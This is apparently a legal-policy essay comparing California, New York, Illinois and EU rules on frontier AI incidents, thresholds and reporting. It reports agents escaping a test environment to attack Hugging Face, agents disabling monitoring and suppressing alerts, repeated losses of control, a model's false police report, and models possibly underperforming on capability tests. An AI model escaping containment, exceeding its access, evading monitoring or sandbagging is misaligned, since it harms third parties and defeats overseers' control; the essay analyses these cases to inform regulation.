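SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Its definition also includes a theft of model weights that results in property damage, and the model doesn't have to be above the computation threshold. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, so the law may protect an engineer whose job is to address the risk of a kind of incident that the employer doesn't have to report.

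### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois define both terms almost exactly as California does, so the laws differ mainly in the duties they impose. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber also set 72 hours. All three texts require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

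The EU defines harm much more broadly. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or monetary damage and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

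The words "specific to" make the definition narrower than it looks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Suppose only the three best models can design a dangerous virus in 2027, but fifty cheap ones can in 2029. The danger would have grown, but a provider could argue that it was no longer specific to the most advanced models and therefore no longer systemic. The code of practice applies similar logic to theft, where it makes more sense, because a provider need not protect a model's weights under the code if anyone can already download a more capable model.

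The code makes the EU's definition more concrete by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

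Manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws. The other three risks resemble California's routes, but the code also includes cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. The supervised attack on the hospital network would therefore be relevant if it was large and sophisticated enough. The code covers both accidents and attacks involving dangerous materials. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples ranging from economic security to animal welfare.

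The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Stealing a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. A developer that has signed the code would therefore report the March theft to the EU within five days of learning that its model was involved, but might not have to report it to California.

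| Matter | California SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Can officials add a less heavily trained model? | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
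| Minimum harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same | Same | No number |
| Cyberattack supervised by people | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Included if large and sophisticated |
| Theft of weights with no injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Five days, for signatories |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (engrossed bill) | 2 to 15 days |

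### Precise definitions and open duties

A lawyer can usually tell quickly whether SB 53 applies to a company, but it is harder to determine what the company must then do. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets no such thresholds itself, and the California committee's analysis confirms that the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

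Suppose two developers test whether their models help untrained people complete a step in making a pathogen. One decides to add safeguards if a model at least doubles their success rate, and the other if a model multiplies it by at least ten. Each then builds a model that multiplies the rate by five. Only the first developer has to add safeguards, but both have obeyed the law.

A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties also give developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break. A company that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" runs less risk of a penalty than one that promises to stop at a stated test score. A developer can also raise its own threshold, provided it publishes the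 change and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the engrossed bill, auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties and examine its internal controls, but they don't have to judge whether its thresholds are sensible. The developer with the tenfold threshold could therefore pass every audit.

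The EU's code also leaves the thresholds to developers but restricts how they set them. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain why the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The tenfold threshold might meet these requirements, but the developer would have to defend it to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

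Legislators have good reasons to leave thresholds open. There is no agreed scale for how much help with a pathogen is too much, and a figure written into a statute in 2025 might already look wrong. Publication lets researchers and journalists compare companies' frameworks, and the company with the weakest one may be embarrassed into improving it. But the company deciding how much risk to accept also profits from releasing the model, while most of the people who would be harmed have no part in the decision.

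Colorado's hiring law imposes fairly definite duties, such as giving an explanation within 30 days, and companies argue about whether the law applies to them. Under the frontier laws, the arguments will instead be about whether a framework is good enough, and in California no official has clear authority to decide that a framework is inadequate.

### The standard for blocking a model

None of the three states' laws expressly lets officials stop a model's release because it is too dangerous. A federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would give the government that power. Politico published the bill's confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

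A judge's decision on whether to block a release would depend mostly on the word "imminent." Suppose government testers estimate that a model creates a 3 percent chance each year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 percent, and almost anyone would call that risk material. But the chance in the next month is only about 0.25 percent. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean "likely to happen soon" would allow the release, and would probably decide the same way in every later month. The standard suits a case in which someone is already using the model to prepare an attack, but by then it may be too late to withdraw the model, especially if its weights are public.

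Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They could also point out that evaluators would need no licence, so a court might rely on evidence from testers whose competence nobody had checked. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

A high standard for blocking a model has some merit, because an order could cost the developer billions of dollars, and a government that could easily block models could use that power against companies it dislikes. Requiring a court's approval directly guards against such abuse. Requiring that harm be imminent adds less protection, because a judge can demand strong evidence of a serious risk without also requiring that the harm be close. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw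 or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate, without requiring that harm be imminent.

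## Whether the definitions cover the risks safety researchers study

Laws on hiring, lending and similar decisions cover almost none of the risks that AI safety researchers study. Frontier AI laws name most of those risks, but California does not require developers to report most incidents in which nobody is killed or injured. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI's case fell below the reporting threshold.

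### Six risks and the words that cover them

Recent research and official documents describe six main risks:

- Models can help people make biological weapons. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on practical laboratory problems.
- Models can carry out cyberattacks or help people to do so. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that they have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities.
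- Models can act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.
- People can lose control of AI agents. OpenAI has admitted that this happened more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.
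- Companies can use dangerous models internally before release, with little outside scrutiny, which is the subject of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).
- AI can speed up AI research. Ziosi describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research and abilities may then grow explosively.

The table compares these risks with three groups of rules. New York and Illinois would produce almost the same results as California.

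| Risk | High-risk uses and consequential decisions | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological attacks | Missed: not a listed use or a decision about a person | Covered if the harm could be large enough: "expert-level assistance" | Covered: the code of practice names it |
| Cyberattacks | Missed: not a listed use | Partly covered: "no meaningful human oversight" excludes attacks that people supervise | Covered if large and sophisticated |
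| Models acting against developers' intentions | Partly covered in the EU: listed systems must be robust | Partly covered: deception must show increased "catastrophic risk" | Partly covered: matters if it could lead to a systemic risk |
| Loss of human control | Partly covered in the EU: "human oversight" of listed systems | Partly covered: a named route, but only for very large harm | Covered: the code names it |
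| Unsafe use before release | Missed: EU duties attach to systems "placed on the market" or "put into service" | Partly covered: frameworks must deal with "internal use" | Partly covered: risks from "development" count, but the Act excludes some testing |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Missed | Missed, unless it creates a catastrophic risk by a named route | Partly covered: a recital mentions models "training other models" |

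Faster AI research is the hardest of these to define because it injures nobody directly. If agents cut the time a company needs to develop its next model from twelve months to four, outside testers and officials have a third of the time to prepare for it. No incident has occurred, and the company may have followed every rule. A developer in California would have to address the faster pace only if it judged that the pace contributed to a weapon, an unsupervised attack or a loss of control. Ziosi argues that the state will need a separate response to this risk.

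### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they were doing.

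Neither set of events involved a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Annex III has no entry for security testing, and neither company had presented these models for a listed use. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat an agent marketed for every purpose as high-risk, but the provider's duties would arise from uses such as recruitment, not from the risk that the agent might attack a website.

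The incidents did not involve consequential decisions either. An intrusion can hurt thousands of people by exposing their data, but it does not determine whether any of them gets a job or a loan. Colorado could not have applied its new statute to the incidents even if the statute had been in force and Hugging Face had been in the state.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is much closer to the risks safety researchers study. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a model could lead to catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. But the law requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk only if it reaches the catastrophic scale, and a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. State officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s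 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The rule on deceiving the developer is the only one that requires no harm, so the state could have relied on it if OpenAI's agents hid their escape from the company's monitors. The rule excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking ability is not such an evaluation. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule would not cover Anthropic's models if the company is right that they concealed nothing.

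### Was either a serious incident in the EU?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
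- serious harm to property or the environment

An intrusion could qualify without physically hurting anyone. If the agents copied personal data about people in the EU, the AI Office could argue that the copying breached obligations that protect a fundamental right. If they only read a public website's source code, the Office would probably have to show serious harm to property, and the Act does not define "serious".

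The experimental status of OpenAI's models is another difficulty, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not mean to test its agents on a real company. The AI Office's best answer is that the duties for models with systemic risk expressly extend to risks from their development. On that reading, the duties are meant to cover accidents during development.

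Commentators disagree about which incidents the EU AI Act requires companies to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did file a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report for another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

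The EU code of practice is more specific than the Act's definition. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits both sets of events better. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but it is voluntary.

The EU's broader powers have mattered more than its definition of an incident. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office can therefore investigate a company's security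 even if people disagree about whether a particular attack was reportable.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models in real systems | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use (EU) | No | No | Security testing is not on the list |
| Consequential decision (Colorado) | No | No | Nobody decided about a person's job, loan or home |
| Critical safety incident (California) | No, according to the state | Probably not | "Death or bodily injury", or deception |
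| Serious incident (EU) | Disputed | Disputed | How serious the harm was, and whether testing counts |

### What the harm thresholds leave out

If an attack like the one in July cost its victim $4 million in investigation and repairs, that would be 0.4 percent of the $1 billion in property damage that California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. Even 250 such attacks in a year, together costing $1 billion, might not count, because the definition requires the damage to come from a single incident.

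Suppose the same agents instead enter a hospital's network and alter a patient's record, so that a nurse gives the wrong dose and the patient falls ill. This probably counts as a loss of control of a model that results in bodily injury, which the developer must report within 15 days. The agents' behavior and the developer's mistakes are the same in both cases, which differ only in whose computer the agents entered.

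Requiring an injury makes the law easier to apply, because a developer can usually tell whether someone was hurt, while many software faults "could have caused serious harm." But the requirement also delays the most useful warnings until after someone has been hurt.

SB 53 may still apply to the July attack because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the published framework, California could seek a penalty without showing that anyone was hurt.

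### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two general laws. The complaint's title page cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. Neither law mentions AI, training computation or a minimum number of deaths.

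The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that the company's testing endangers anyone who uses a connected computer, and calls the testing a nuisance on that basis. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

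Section 17200's ban on "unlawful" practices generally lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the attorney general's choice of this law does not by itself rule out arguments based on SB 53.

The civil penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations, each of which carries up to $2,500 in a Section 17200 case. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person who read a misleading promise, the total could be enormous. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties in either case.

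OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It could also argue that an attack on one company is a private harm, since a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state will presumably answer that the danger extends to everyone OpenAI's agents could attack next. No court has ruled on these points.

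General laws filled a gap left by a precise definition, but like other standards, they don't spell out in advance what compliance requires, so OpenAI may have to wait years to learn how securely it should have tested its models. The state also had to gather the facts itself. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. A duty to report the attack would have given officials a basic account much sooner.

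Advocacy groups had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under section 17200 that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to Philadelphia police. A false report could lead officers to investigate an innocent person, but it would not count as a consequential decision under Colorado's law or a catastrophe under California's.

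### Present harms and forecast catastrophes

People who want stronger frontier laws argue that rules on hiring and lending miss the gravest dangers. The state's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If they are right, legislators cannot wait for a disaster before writing a law, as they have for many other technologies. By contrast, an employer can withdraw an unfair hiring program, and a court can compensate the people it rejected. Gluck and colleagues found that state legislators have nevertheless proposed far more bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions than on frontier models.

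Defenders of the decision laws reply that these laws deal with harm that is already happening. Dutch officials, who used a risk-scoring algorithm among other methods, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and some families lost their homes. Such cases justify a right to an explanation without any forecast of future harm. Colorado's legislators also never claimed that their statute would stop a cyberattack, so it makes little sense to fault the statute for not doing so.

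Critics of catastrophe definitions can also argue that these definitions depend on very uncertain forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters could extrapolate from similar past events, but there are none. They could calculate from an accepted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but AI has no such theory. The third way is personal judgment, but experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

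That uncertainty makes it hard to compare the two kinds of harm. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people at 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true expected toll could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000. A legislator who thinks 100,000 wrongful job rejections are as bad as 50 deaths would consider the rejections worse at the low end of that range and the attacks worse at the high end.

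The events of 2026 settle part of this dispute. Ziosi observes that risks which used to be hypothetical have become documented concerns, and the incidents showed that agents can escape a test and attack a stranger's computers. But they are much weaker evidence about the chance that an escape will kill more than 50 people. They support duties to contain and monitor models more strongly than they support any particular estimate of catastrophe.

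A legislature can pass both kinds of law, as Connecticut did, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities. Passing both would still leave serious present harms uncovered. According to Boone, at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. Those states are relying on other laws. A conversation that encourages suicide is neither a decision about someone's job or loan nor a single incident that kills 50 people.

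### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. Aviation regulators generally waive penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, because they learn more from the reports than they would gain from fines.

OpenAI has similarly asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. These incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This wording doesn't require injury, so it should cover the Hugging Face attack and probably most of Anthropic's incidents.

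The words "third party" would exclude some of the most worrying events. According to California's complaint, swarms of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The wording would also exclude cases where agents disable their own company's monitoring. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls, but a duty to protect against such models would not require companies to report these events. A better definition would cover any unauthorised escape from a test environment and any successful interference with monitoring, whoever owns the computers.

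A broad definition would produce many reports. The advocacy groups' complaint says that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. If California received 3,000 reports a year and each took an official ten hours, the state would need about 18 full-time officials. It could instead require a short log entry for every event and a full report for only the worst 5 percent. At ten minutes an entry and ten hours a report, one or two officials could handle the work. Someone would have to define "worst", but an event wrongly left out of that group would still have a log entry.

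Companies may also look less carefully for incidents if each report could become evidence against them. Confidentiality and limited protection from penalties would encourage honesty, as in aviation, but would make it harder for victims and the public to hold a careless company responsible. A reasonable compromise would prevent a report from being used against the company but leave the company liable for its conduct, so that California could still sue over an attack like the one on Hugging Face using other evidence.

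Near-miss reporting cannot help with incidents that nobody notices. OpenAI could not have reported the July attack on its first day, because the company did not know about it then. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty, which OpenAI's proposal includes. Neither duty would do much about a model that gives one person expert help with a pathogen, since the conversation may look like ordinary research. They would also do little about AI research that speeds up without any incident.

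### Triggers based on capability

Under a capability-based trigger, duties would begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network without help, regardless of the amount of computation used, whether the model has been released, or whether anyone has been injured. The trigger would cover laboratory use and small models that learned dangerous skills from larger ones. It could also cover AI research if legislators set a limit on how much of that research agents can do unaided.

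The main cost is reliable testing. Suppose a law applies once a model completes at least 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 25 percent. With 20 tasks, the model needs four successes and has about a 23 percent chance of falling short. With 200 tasks, that chance drops to about 4 percent. If each task costs $5,000 to design and run, the 200-task test costs $1 million instead of $100,000. Developers would also need to replace any tasks that leaked into training data.

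A company also has an interest in a low score, so it could test the model with poor tools or too little time. A capable model might itself underperform. Outside testers would make weak testing by the company less of a problem, but they would need access to unreleased models and the expertise to get the best performance out of them. The law would then depend on the testers' judgment, much as the hiring laws depend on employers' judgment. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to check, although it is a worse measure of danger.

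Testing for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents were under evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents entered real systems during security tests. A law that required more such tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause the incidents it was meant to prevent. Lawmakers could use a computation threshold to select models for testing, so that containment rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The test results could then trigger the heavier duties. The threshold would still miss small models with dangerous abilities unless officials could add them individually, as the Commission can in the EU.
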